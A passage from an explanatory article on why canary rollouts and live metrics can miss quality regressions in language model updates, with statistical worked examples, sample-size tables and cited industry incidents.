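# Why canary windows and live metrics miss regressions in language model updates

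## How a staged rollout decides whether an update is good

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models, and the companies that run them change them often. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's everyday model in May and June and replaced it in August, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the August release. When an update makes a model worse at something, engineers call the change a regression.

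Companies usually guard against regressions with a staged rollout, a method that comes from ordinary software. They give the new version to a small share of users and compare its live metrics with those of the old version. A live metric is anything measured on real use, such as the error rate or the share of replies that get a thumbs-up. If nothing looks wrong, they extend the new version step by step to everyone. A staged rollout catches crashes and slow responses well, but it can pass an update that makes a language model worse, and most of the reasons concern the conditions the comparison needs to work.

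### The canary and the control

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Workbook, describes canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time, then deciding whether to continue the rollout. The part that gets the change is the canary, and the part still running the old version is the control.

Engineers watch the canary for a period called the canary window. If the canary looks bad, they restore the old version, which is called a rollback. If it looks fine, they send the change to a larger share of traffic, perhaps from 1% to 10% to half, and decide again at each stage. Some defects will reach users whatever engineers do beforehand, because test environments never quite match the real service, and a canary limits how many users those defects reach.

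Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B test, which splits users or requests between two versions and compares the results over the same period. Running both versions at the same time matters because people use services differently at weekends. If a team replaced the old version outright on a Monday and compared the days before with the days after, it would be comparing a weekend with a working week.

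Many rollouts also include a soak period, a wait between stages that gives slower problems time to appear. Google Cloud's *About rollout sequencing with custom stages*, a manual for upgrading clusters of servers, allows a soak of up to 30 days per stage. Its example is a community bank that waits three days after each of its first three stages and four days after the next, so a new version soaks for 13 days before it reaches the bank's most important region. The bank's administrator then shortens one wait because a routine patch looks stable.

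In Google's example of a canary release, the new version of a small web service has a defect that makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. If only 5% of requests go to that version, the failure rate across the whole service is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. Fewer users see errors than in a full release, but engineers may miss the defect because an extra 1% can be lost among errors from other causes.

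Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests in an hour and the old version fails once in a thousand. The canary receives 5,000 requests and fails 1,000 of them, while the control receives 95,000 and fails 95. Across the whole service, that is 1,095 failures, or about 1.1%, which an engineer might mistake for a temporary problem. Measured separately, the failure rates are 20% for the canary and 0.1% for the control. The monitoring therefore has to record which version served each request so that engineers can compare the two rates.

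Google makes too many changes for people to look at most of these charts. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It takes at least five minutes of metrics from the canary and the control, runs a statistical test on each pair, and returns PASS or FAIL. A single failed check normally fails the change, though the system learns to disregard failures that are typical for a given service. Davidovič and Beyer credit it with probably preventing hundreds of serious outages. But the system only tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. A PASS means that it found no alarming difference on the chosen metrics, so both versions could still be bad.

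### What the comparison needs

The canary has to receive traffic that represents the whole. Google warns against ending a canary after a handful of queries when queries are diverse, and notes that a service with more similar requests needs less traffic. A chatbot is close to the worst case because one user wants a recipe and the next wants a contract checked. Timing also matters because many performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at four in the morning will miss them.

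The results of a staged rollout also depend on who gets the update first. The Next Web (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited group of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. The selected organisations are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, so a difference between the two groups could come from either the customers or the model.

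Google advises ranking candidate metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping only the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. Someone must then decide how much change in each metric is acceptable. Limits that are too loose let bad releases through, while limits that are too strict block good ones and cause false alarms, which eventually lead people to ignore the canary.

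A metric must also be attributable, meaning that a change in it probably comes from the update. Total processor use on a machine is a poor choice because other programs on the machine also affect it. Processor time spent on the service's own requests is better. Google advises running only one canary at a time, partly because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's signals.

A metric must also not cover a longer interval than the canary window. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the team judges it by errors per hour, half of the measured hour comes from before the canary started, and an unrelated fault in that half hour can lead the team to reject a good release. The window must also last at least as long as one unit of work. This hardly matters for a web page, where a request takes about a second, but encoding a video can take far longer, and a canary that ends before the first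 video is finished has tested very little.

The unit of work for a language model is hard to define. A reply takes seconds, and a programming session can take hours. When someone relies on a chatbot for marriage advice, a single piece of work, measured by its effects, may last weeks.

All of this conflicts with the release schedule. A team that releases daily cannot run week-long canaries one at a time, and a team that releases twenty times a day has to decide much faster still. Google calls canarying a balancing act and suggests using the record of past canaries to set the length of the window.

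Crashes and latency (the time a user waits for a response) suit this procedure very well. The server records each failed request automatically, and nobody has to judge whether the response was good. An increase in either failures or waiting time is bad. A healthy service has a low, steady failure rate, so a serious fault is easy to see, and because requests take seconds, the evidence arrives within minutes. Davidovič and Beyer describe the ideal metric similarly, as stable when the system is healthy and drastically different when it is not, and they report that such metrics are surprisingly rare even at Google.

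Even error codes can be ambiguous. Code 404, "not found", may mean that the server has lost a page or that someone shared a mistyped link, so Google suggests leaving such codes out of the comparison and checking important pages separately. The problem is much bigger with a language model. When a chatbot gives wrong advice about a drug dose, the server still sends the reply at normal speed with a success code, so the mistake doesn't show up in the error rate or latency.

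### What changes in a model update

A model update can change the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launch, each with new training on example responses and then on scores for the model's own responses. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one candidate. A canary tests all of these adjustments together, so engineers cannot tell from it which one caused a problem, or whether two harmless adjustments became harmful in combination.

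A company can also make a model worse without changing its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its programming assistant to three changes of this kind. One changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. To make the assistant less wordy, Anthropic told it to keep text between steps to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic released the change on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

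Another change was to reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on March 4 because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen, and restored it on April 7 after users complained that the assistant had become less intelligent. A canary that measured latency, one of the two best metrics in Google's example, would have recorded the March change as an improvement. The remaining fault was a bug in the software that manages a conversation's history. It kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour.

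Faults in the serving software, which carries requests to the model and runs it on the chips, can also make responses worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that such faults degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong place and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, in a compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for a chip), affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

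This layer changes all the time. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes new ways of routing requests, reusing stored work and drafting several words at once for the main model to check. It also reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the core code that does the model's arithmetic, as part of a set of improvements that cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI checks such code with verification tools, but each of these changes still counts as an update because a mistake in it can alter what users read while the model's name stays the same.

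### The checks before release

A canary is normally the last of several checks. OpenAI listed its checks in May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that users in the A/B test seemed to like.

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It treated the scores as a proxy for how useful a model would be. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate model, in what the company called "vibe checks", to find faults that automated tests and A/B tests might miss.

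Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested responses in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) more to track progress than to stop a launch. Potentially more dangerous models got further tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

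A candidate that passed went into the canary, an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Unlike a crash count, a rating depends on whether the user noticed a fault, cared about it and bothered to click, and a pattern of use needs interpreting before anyone can call it good or bad.

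In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a candidate model. The more problems a company catches before release, the less depends on the canary, but the canary is left with the harder cases that the earlier checks missed.

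### Five conditions for catching a regression

Put together, the requirements come to this. A canary catches a regression only if all five of the following hold:

1. The fault occurs in the canary's traffic.
2. Something records it.
3. The metric moves in the direction of harm, so that a worse model produces a worse number.
4. The difference between canary and control stands out from noise, the ordinary variation that would be there anyway.
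5. All this happens before the canary window closes.

Google's defective web service meets all of these conditions. A fifth of the canary's requests fail, and the server logs each failure, which raises the error rate. The 20% failure rate is far above the background rate, and a few minutes are enough to detect it.

A canary catches a regression only if all five conditions hold, so it can miss many regressions even when each condition usually holds. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a canary would catch 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of regressions. At 80%, it would catch about 33%. These figures are only illustrative, because real conditions are not independent and nobody has measured their probabilities for language models.

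A live test can miss a regression that shows up in offline testing. Before the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested the model in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. The share of replies on self-harm that broke its policies tripled, from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9%. OpenAI called the regression statistically significant, but reported that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity.

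Real users may almost never have conversations like the simulated ones, in which case the live result is reassuring. Or they may have them, but too few were in the test to stand out, or the monitoring missed the bad replies. The live result looks clean in all three cases. Each later section covers one or more of the five conditions, starting with noise, where calculation can answer the most.

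## How many conversations it takes to see a regression

Even when two groups of users get the same model, one group will get more bad answers than the other because its members happened to ask harder questions. An engineer who compares a canary with a control therefore has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The engineer can raise a false alarm about an update that did no harm, or miss a real regression.

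By convention, engineers set the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time when the two versions are equally good. How often it misses a regression depends on the size of the regression and the number of observations. Statistical power is the probability that the test flags a real regression of a given size. The usual target is 80%, so a test that meets it still misses one in five regressions of that size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest regression that the test would flag with that power.

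### The sample-size formula

When the metric is the share of conversations that fail, a conversation counts only after it has been judged by a user who clicks thumbs-down, a paid reviewer or a second model. If the true failure rate is p and each group contains n judged conversations, the difference between the two observed failure rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(2p(1 − p)/n).

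The test flags a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone exceeds that only 5% of the time. A real regression of exactly 1.96 standard errors would still fall short half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. For 80% power the regression must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the regression d equal to 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives 15.7p(1 − p)/d², which rounds to:

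n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

That is the number of judged conversations needed in each group, where p is the average of the two failure rates. A canary normally runs against a much larger control group, whose observed failure rate hardly varies by chance. This removes about half of the noise, so the canary needs about half as many conversations, or 8p(1 − p)/d².

| Rise in failure rate | Judged conversations per group, equal groups | Judged conversations in a small canary |
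|---|---|---|
| 5.0% to 10.0% | 440 | 220 |
| 5.0% to 6.0% | 8,300 | 4,200 |
| 5.0% to 5.5% | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 166,000 | 83,000 |

Because the formula squares d, halving the regression quadruples the number of conversations. Rarer failures also cost more. For a rise of one tenth in the failure rate, n is roughly 1,600/p, so a failure that is five times rarer needs about five times as many conversations. (Failures too rare to turn up in the canary at all are a separate problem.)

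Detecting a large regression takes only a small sample. In Google's example of a defective web service, failures rise from 0.1% to 20%, and about 36 requests per group would be enough to detect the change. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added some general-purpose rules to the prompts of a small language model, Qwen 2.5, and the number of answers that passed a check on citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30.

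OpenAI found a self-harm regression in GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations but not in live ones. If live conversations had worsened by as much, from 3.3% to 9.9%, the formula shows that about 230 judged replies on self-harm in each group would have given 80% power to detect it. So noise can explain why the regression didn't appear in live conversations only if OpenAI judged very few such replies, or if the live increase was much smaller than the simulated one.

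### Conversations that nobody judges

Most users never rate anything. If they rate 2% of conversations, a canary that needs 16,000 ratings needs 800,000 conversations to collect them.

A company can have a second model judge every conversation instead, but the judge's mistakes make a regression harder to detect. Suppose the judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly marks 5% of good conversations as failures. If the true failure rate rises from 5.0% to 5.5%, the measured rate rises from 8.75% to about 9.13%. Because the difference is smaller and the background rate is higher, the canary needs about 46,000 judged conversations rather than 16,000.

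Repeated use by the same people raises the required number of conversations again. The formula assumes that every conversation is independent evidence, but someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice ten times in a week will tend to have similar experiences each time. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per person and r is the correlation between the outcomes of one person's conversations. With 10 conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the canary needs about 45,000 judged conversations instead of 16,000. At a correlation of 1, ten conversations with one person would count as a single observation.

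You can't simply multiply the correction for repeated use by the correction for missing ratings. If people rate 2% of their conversations at random, few of them will rate more than one, so the ratings are close to independent and the correction for repeated use is small. Both corrections matter when a small group of enthusiasts does most of the rating, because many of the ratings then come from the same people. A team that ignores this correlation will also get more false alarms than the 5% it planned for, because it counts correlated ratings as independent evidence.

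### Testing a published recipe

Commey recommends sending a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic, monitoring latency, error rates and user feedback for 24–48 hours, and rolling back if satisfaction or pass rates drop. This is a sensible way to limit damage, and it will catch crashes on almost any service. Whether it catches a decline in quality depends on how many conversations the service handles, which Commey leaves out.

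The table gives the minimum detectable effect at each end of the recipe for a small service with 5,000 conversations a day and a large one with 10 million, starting from a 5% failure rate and ignoring repeated use.

| Service and canary | Conversations in canary | Detectable rise if every conversation is judged | Detectable rise if users rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5% for 24 hours | 250 | about 5 points | over 40 points |
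| Small, 10% for 48 hours | 1,000 | about 2 points | about 20 points |
| Large, 5% for 24 hours | 500,000 | 0.09 points | 0.6 points |
| Large, 10% for 48 hours | 2,000,000 | 0.04 points | 0.3 points |

User ratings are close to useless on the small service. Even the longer canary collects only about 20 ratings, so the failure rate would have to jump from 5% to about 25% before the test had an 80% chance of flagging it. A 10% canary would have to run for about 32 days to detect a rise to 5.5% if every conversation were judged, or for more than four years if it relied on ratings alone. Splitting the traffic evenly would cut the 32 days to 13, but it would expose half of the users to the possible regression.

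The large service detects regressions much better, but it can still miss small ones. Reliably detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% takes 83,000 ratings. The longest canary the recipe allows collects 40,000, which gives it a roughly even chance of catching the rise. After the full release, that rise would mean 10,000 more failed conversations a day.

Rules of thumb for offline tests have a similar weakness. Commey suggests 400 to 600 test cases per version to detect a 5-point difference. The formula gives 576 for a model that passes about 90% of the cases, but 1,600 for one that passes half.

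### Checking often and checking many metrics

All these figures assume that engineers look at the result once, at the end. In practice they watch a chart. If a team applies the 5% test five times at equal intervals as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. If it checks every hour for 48 hours, the chance is about 32%. Each check adds to the risk of a false alarm, but successive checks share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly than it would with 48 separate experiments.

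Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. The classic one, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, keeps a running score. Suppose the old version fails 5.0% of the time and the team wants to catch a rise to 5.5%. Each failed conversation is slightly more likely under the higher rate, so it adds the logarithm of 5.5/5.0, about 0.095, to the score. Each good conversation subtracts about 0.005. The team stops and rolls back the update if the score reaches 3.47, or stops and clears the update if the score falls to −1.58. Those limits come from the same error rates as before.

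On average, this test needs about 9,600 judged conversations when the regression is real and about 5,900 when there is none, compared with 16,000 for a fixed-size test. If the failure rate rises to 20%, it stops after about 230. A sequential test can therefore end a canary very early when the regression is severe. It saves far fewer conversations when the regression is small, and an unlucky run can need more than 16,000.

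Netflix has used sequential tests on its software canaries. These tests let engineers monitor the results continuously while keeping the false-alarm rate under control. They compare the whole distribution of a metric rather than its average, so they can also detect a change that affects only the slowest requests. For AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78% in experiments with five models.

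Watching many metrics raises the false-alarm rate in much the same way. Google suggests a maximum of a dozen metrics. With a 5% test on each, a harmless update has a 46% chance of failing at least one if the metrics are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by twelve and applies the stricter limit to every metric. To keep 80% power under that limit, the canary needs about 75% more data. Bhardwaj uses the milder Holm–Bonferroni correction, which applies the strictest limit only to the metric with the strongest evidence of a change and relaxes it step by step for the others.

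Teams that skip these corrections usually end up loosening their thresholds after enough false alarms, and a looser threshold means more misses.

### When the difference is not significant

Suppose 55 of the 1,000 judged conversations in a canary fail, against a long-run rate of 5.0% in the control. The difference of half a point is nowhere near statistically significant, so a dashboard would show green. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from an improvement of 0.9 points to a deterioration of 1.9 points. If the true failure rate had risen to 5.5%, a test of this size would have detected the increase only about one time in ten, so the dashboard would have shown green almost as often as if the rate had not changed.

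Medical researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to such trials, warns that a trial unable to tell an effective therapy from an ineffective one can still produce a positive result, because it finds no difference between the groups. A trial meant to prove a drug better is protected from this error, because it fails if it is too insensitive to detect a difference. A canary that passes every update it cannot flag has no such protection, so a badly chosen metric or a tiny sample makes it easier for an update to pass.

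Showing that an update is harmless instead requires choosing a margin for the acceptable increase in failure rate and checking that the whole confidence interval for the increase falls below it. With a margin of half a percentage point and a failure rate of 5%, that takes about 15,000 judged conversations if the two versions are equally good, and more if the new one is slightly worse. Catching a regression of the same size takes about as many conversations.

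Bhardwaj accounts for statistical power by letting a test return inconclusive as well as pass or fail. A test fails if the decline is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. It passes if the result is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a decline of that minimum size. Any other result is inconclusive.

The same idea applies to a single version that must meet a fixed standard. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its trials. After 50 trials, the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. That range includes rates below the standard, so the result is inconclusive, as it still is after 100 trials. After 200, the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes. Most canary dashboards would have shown a 90% success rate and a pass from the start.

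To get more information from each trial, Bhardwaj also compares the path an agent takes, such as the tools it uses and the number of steps, rather than only whether it succeeded. In the experiments, this method had 86% power where comparing successes and failures had 0%. However, it detects changes in how an agent works, which are not necessarily regressions.

Requiring proof that an update is better also has a drawback. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that requires such proof before it permanently replaces a classifier, a model that sorts records into categories such as types of forest. When a classifier's accuracy drops because the world has changed, the system trains a replacement and tests it in a two-stage canary. The replacement handles a fifth of the cases in the first stage and all of them in the second. The system keeps it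 only if it does measurably better than the old model on the 600 labelled cases of the final stage.

Both models score the same cases, a paired comparison, which usually needs far less data than comparing two separate groups. Only the cases that exactly one model gets right say anything about which is better, so the number needed depends on how common those cases are. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate how many labelled cases give 80% power:

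| True difference in accuracy | One model right on 5% of cases | On 10% of cases | On 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67 | 135 | 270 |
| 3 points | 187 | 376 | 753 |
| 1 point | 1,695 | 3,391 | 6,782 |

These figures assume a lenient standard that passes a replacement no better than the old model about 16% of the time. At the conventional 5%, the figures roughly double. Even at the lenient standard, the 600-case stage reliably detects only differences of 1.7 to 3.4 points. By the same arithmetic, a replacement that is truly 1 point better has between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of promotion. The system also checks for a losing replacement during each stage, and the researchers acknowledge that these repeated checks cause extra false rollbacks.

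They then ran the system on 13 streams of data with and without the canary. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When retraining counted the same as a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, which also removed the ability to roll back, raised the score on 11 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on one. On the two streams built from forest data, the system without a canary retrained 99 times per run instead of about 60, and the extra replacements were worth the penalty. The result could reverse if the penalty for retraining were high enough.

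This experiment is weak evidence about chatbots because its streams are tables of data with a correct answer for every case, the answers arrive after a fixed delay, and the canary is simulated. More importantly, the old classifiers were getting worse, so each rejected replacement left a declining model in place. A chatbot's old version mostly stays as good as it was, so rejecting an update does less harm. But the experiment shows that a canary too small to detect a modest improvement will reject many good updates if they must be proven better to pass. A company that won't accept this will go back to passing any update that isn't visibly worse.

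A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but that may not lead to better decisions. Sadeghian and colleagues found that spreading the canary's cases more evenly over time made its accuracy estimate 2.3 times tighter. On a stream of electricity data, however, the system made no better decisions, because the cases that came after the canary window differed from those in it.

### Small declines add up

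Any workable test tolerates some decline. Suppose a team accepts a rise of up to 0.5 percentage points in the failure rate per release, and ten releases in a row each add 0.4 points. Even if the team measures the failure rate perfectly, all ten pass and the rate climbs from 5% to 9%. A canary of 1,000 judged conversations only estimates the rate and has about an 8% chance of flagging each release, so on average it would stop fewer than one of the ten.

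OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so ten would take two years at that rate. Changes to instructions, settings and serving software are much more frequent. Commey warns that a series of prompt edits that each look harmless can substantially change how a system behaves.

Companies release updates to make models better, and the improvements probably cancel the declines in the qualities a company is working on, but nothing guarantees this for other qualities. Two of the changes that Anthropic reversed in April 2026 were aimed at shorter responses and less waiting, and both reduced quality somewhat. A company under steady pressure to cut costs and delays will keep making such trade-offs, and their side effects will tend to add up.

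Drug researchers call the equivalent problem biocreep. A slightly worse treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard. The next treatment is then compared with it, and may be slightly worse again. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, trace the concern to at least 2003 and report that members of the US Congress later prompted an official study of how the drug regulator used such trials.

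Gladstone and Vach collected 174 trials to see how well their margins protected patients. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as cured or not cured, the median margin allowed the new treatment to do 10 percentage points worse. For each trial, they simulated 10,000 more of the same size, assuming that 69% of new treatments were at least slightly worse than the standard. The simulated trials filtered out some of the worse treatments, but in the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were still worse than the standard.

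The 69% figure depends heavily on the assumption about new treatments. When Gladstone and Vach assumed that only half of new treatments were worse, the average share of worse treatments among those that passed fell to 36%. Their simulation measures a risk and does not show that medicine has deteriorated. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for model updates, so the size of the risk there is unknown.

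A gradual decline is harder to detect when the two groups mix. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Groups also mix in a canary when some of its users' requests go to the old version. If a tenth of those requests do, the measured difference shrinks by a tenth, and detecting it takes about 23% more data.

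*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials of the reference drug against a placebo, not only on the latest head-to-head comparison. A software team can similarly compare each release with a fixed older version as well as with its predecessor. In the example of the ten releases, detecting a single 0.4-point step takes about 49,000 judged conversations per group for the first release and about 80,000 for the last, because the failure rate has risen by then. Detecting the whole 4-point decline between the original version and the tenth release takes about 650 per group. The team can make that comparison on live traffic only if it keeps some users on the original version, which is called a holdback.

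## What random outputs do to the comparison

A chatbot that gets the same question twice will often give two different answers, which engineers call nondeterminism. This makes regressions harder to detect in tests that run both versions on the same prompts, and it makes faults harder to find once users start to complain. But it adds no noise when a canary counts yes-or-no failures and each prompt gets one answer.

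### Where the randomness comes from

Most of the randomness in a language model's output is deliberate. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One early difference can change everything after it, because the model continues from what it has already written. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

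Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the remaining randomness to arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

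The researchers attribute the random outputs to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. For efficiency, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. So a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common alternative explanation is that graphics chips run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. But when the researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, they got exactly the same result each time.

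To measure the effect, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so answers can differ in wording without differing in quality.

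The researchers then switched to calculations that keep the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests, though the researchers had done little to speed it up. A service that runs above temperature 0 would also have to reuse the same random numbers to repeat an answer.

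Outputs also vary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips or software versions. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and has to check each change on all three kinds.

### Why an ordinary canary loses nothing

A model that fails 5% of the time may fail because 5% of prompts are too hard for it, or because random sampling occasionally produces a bad answer to any prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separate these causes by splitting the variance of a score (the square of its typical spread) into variation between prompts and variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

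For a yes-or-no outcome, let pᵢ be the probability that prompt i fails, and p the average over all prompts. Then:

average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p(1 − p)

The first term is the variation between prompts and the second is the variation between repeated answers. When you add them, everything that depends on the individual prompts cancels out, leaving only the overall failure rate. Here are three models that all fail 5% of the time:

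| How the model fails | Variance between prompts | Variance between repeated answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on 5% of prompts, never on the rest | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Half the time on 10% of prompts, never on the rest | 0.0225 | 0.0250 | 0.0475 |
| 5% of the time on every prompt | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

A canary runs each live prompt once and records a pass or a fail. If the prompts are independent, nobody could tell from those records which of the three models produced them. The small canary therefore needs 16,000 judged conversations to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.5%, whichever of the three models it runs.

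Randomness even helps a little when a user repeats a prompt. If one user sends the same prompt ten times, a deterministic model produces the same result ten times, which counts as one observation. With the middle model in the table, the correlation between the ten results is 0.0225/0.0475, or about 0.47. That gives a design effect of 5.3, so the ten conversations count as roughly two independent observations.

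All of this assumes a fixed failure rate, but changing the temperature can change that rate. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from one third to 100%. The model averages 67% with normal sampling and 75% at temperature 0. If an update makes answers more random and more of them fail as a result, that increase in failures is a real regression for the canary to detect.

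With graded scores, by contrast, random outputs increase the number of replies needed. Suppose a second model marks each reply out of 10. The average mark varies between prompts with a variance of 1, and repeated answers to one prompt vary around their average with a variance of 1. The total variance is 2, so detecting a drop of 0.1 marks takes 16 × 2/0.1² = 3,200 replies per group. If every reply got its prompt's average mark, 1,600 would be enough.

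With yes-or-no outcomes, a deterministic model's average on each prompt is either 0 or 1. Random answers move some of these averages to values in between. If the overall average stays the same, this reduces the variance between prompts by exactly as much as it increases the variance between answers to the same prompt, so the total doesn't change. The two changes need not cancel on a ten-point scale or for metrics such as reply length.

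### Paired comparisons pay the price

A paired comparison runs both versions on the same prompts. This cancels the variation between prompts to the extent that the same prompts are hard for both versions, but it can't cancel the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. How much of the variation comes from each source therefore matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to the canary.

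Suppose a model fails at random half the time on 20% of prompts and always succeeds on the rest. If a team runs it twice, the results will differ on about half of those unreliable prompts, or 10% of all prompts, even though the model hasn't changed.

For a paired test with 80% power, the number of prompts is:

n = 7.84(D − d²)/d²

Here D is the share of prompts on which the two versions disagree, d is the decline, and 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 standard errors used earlier. If both versions are deterministic and the update breaks 1% of prompts and affects no others, D is 1% and the team needs about 780 prompts. The team will see about eight disagreements, all failures of the new version, and a result that lopsided rarely happens by chance.

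Now suppose the answers are random and the update makes the coin-flip prompts fail 55% of the time instead of 50%. The decline is again 1 point, but D is 10%, so the team needs about 7,800 prompts. It will see about 780 disagreements, roughly 430 against the new version and 350 against the old one. Most of these disagreements are due to chance, and the team has to detect the imbalance among them.

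Pairing is still worth doing. In this example, the failure rate rises from 10% to 11%. Detecting that increase with two separate groups takes about 15,000 answers from each version, nearly twice as many as the paired test.

The example is close to what Wang measured across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of the paired difference was about p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, or half of what two separate groups would give. At a 10% failure rate, that implies disagreement on about 9% of prompts. Wang's data come entirely from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the pattern may not hold for conversations about things like a user's marriage.

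Setting the temperature to 0 probably won't reduce the number of prompts needed from 7,800 back to 780. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that repeated answers contributed most of the noise at temperature 0.8 and differences between prompts contributed most at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. If the right answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one, the model always passes at temperature 0, but a tiny change in its weights can make it always fail. An update can flip many such prompts in both directions, which also adds noise. The figure of 780 is a best case because it assumes that the update changes results only on the prompts it breaks.

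Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the model's behaviour. A company that tests at temperature 0 but serves users at a higher setting is testing different behaviour from what its users get.

### What repeated answers recover

A better way to reduce this noise is to have each version answer every prompt several times and compare the averages. Averaging K answers per prompt divides the variance from random outputs by K. The table shows how many prompts a paired test then needs to detect a 1-point decline when 20% of prompts are coin flips. In the middle column, the update slightly lowers the success rate on all the coin-flip prompts. In the last column, it breaks 1% of prompts that used to work and doesn't affect the coin-flip prompts.

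| Answers per prompt from each version | Prompts needed, decline spread over coin flips | Prompts needed, decline confined to 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,800 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 810 | 1,600 |

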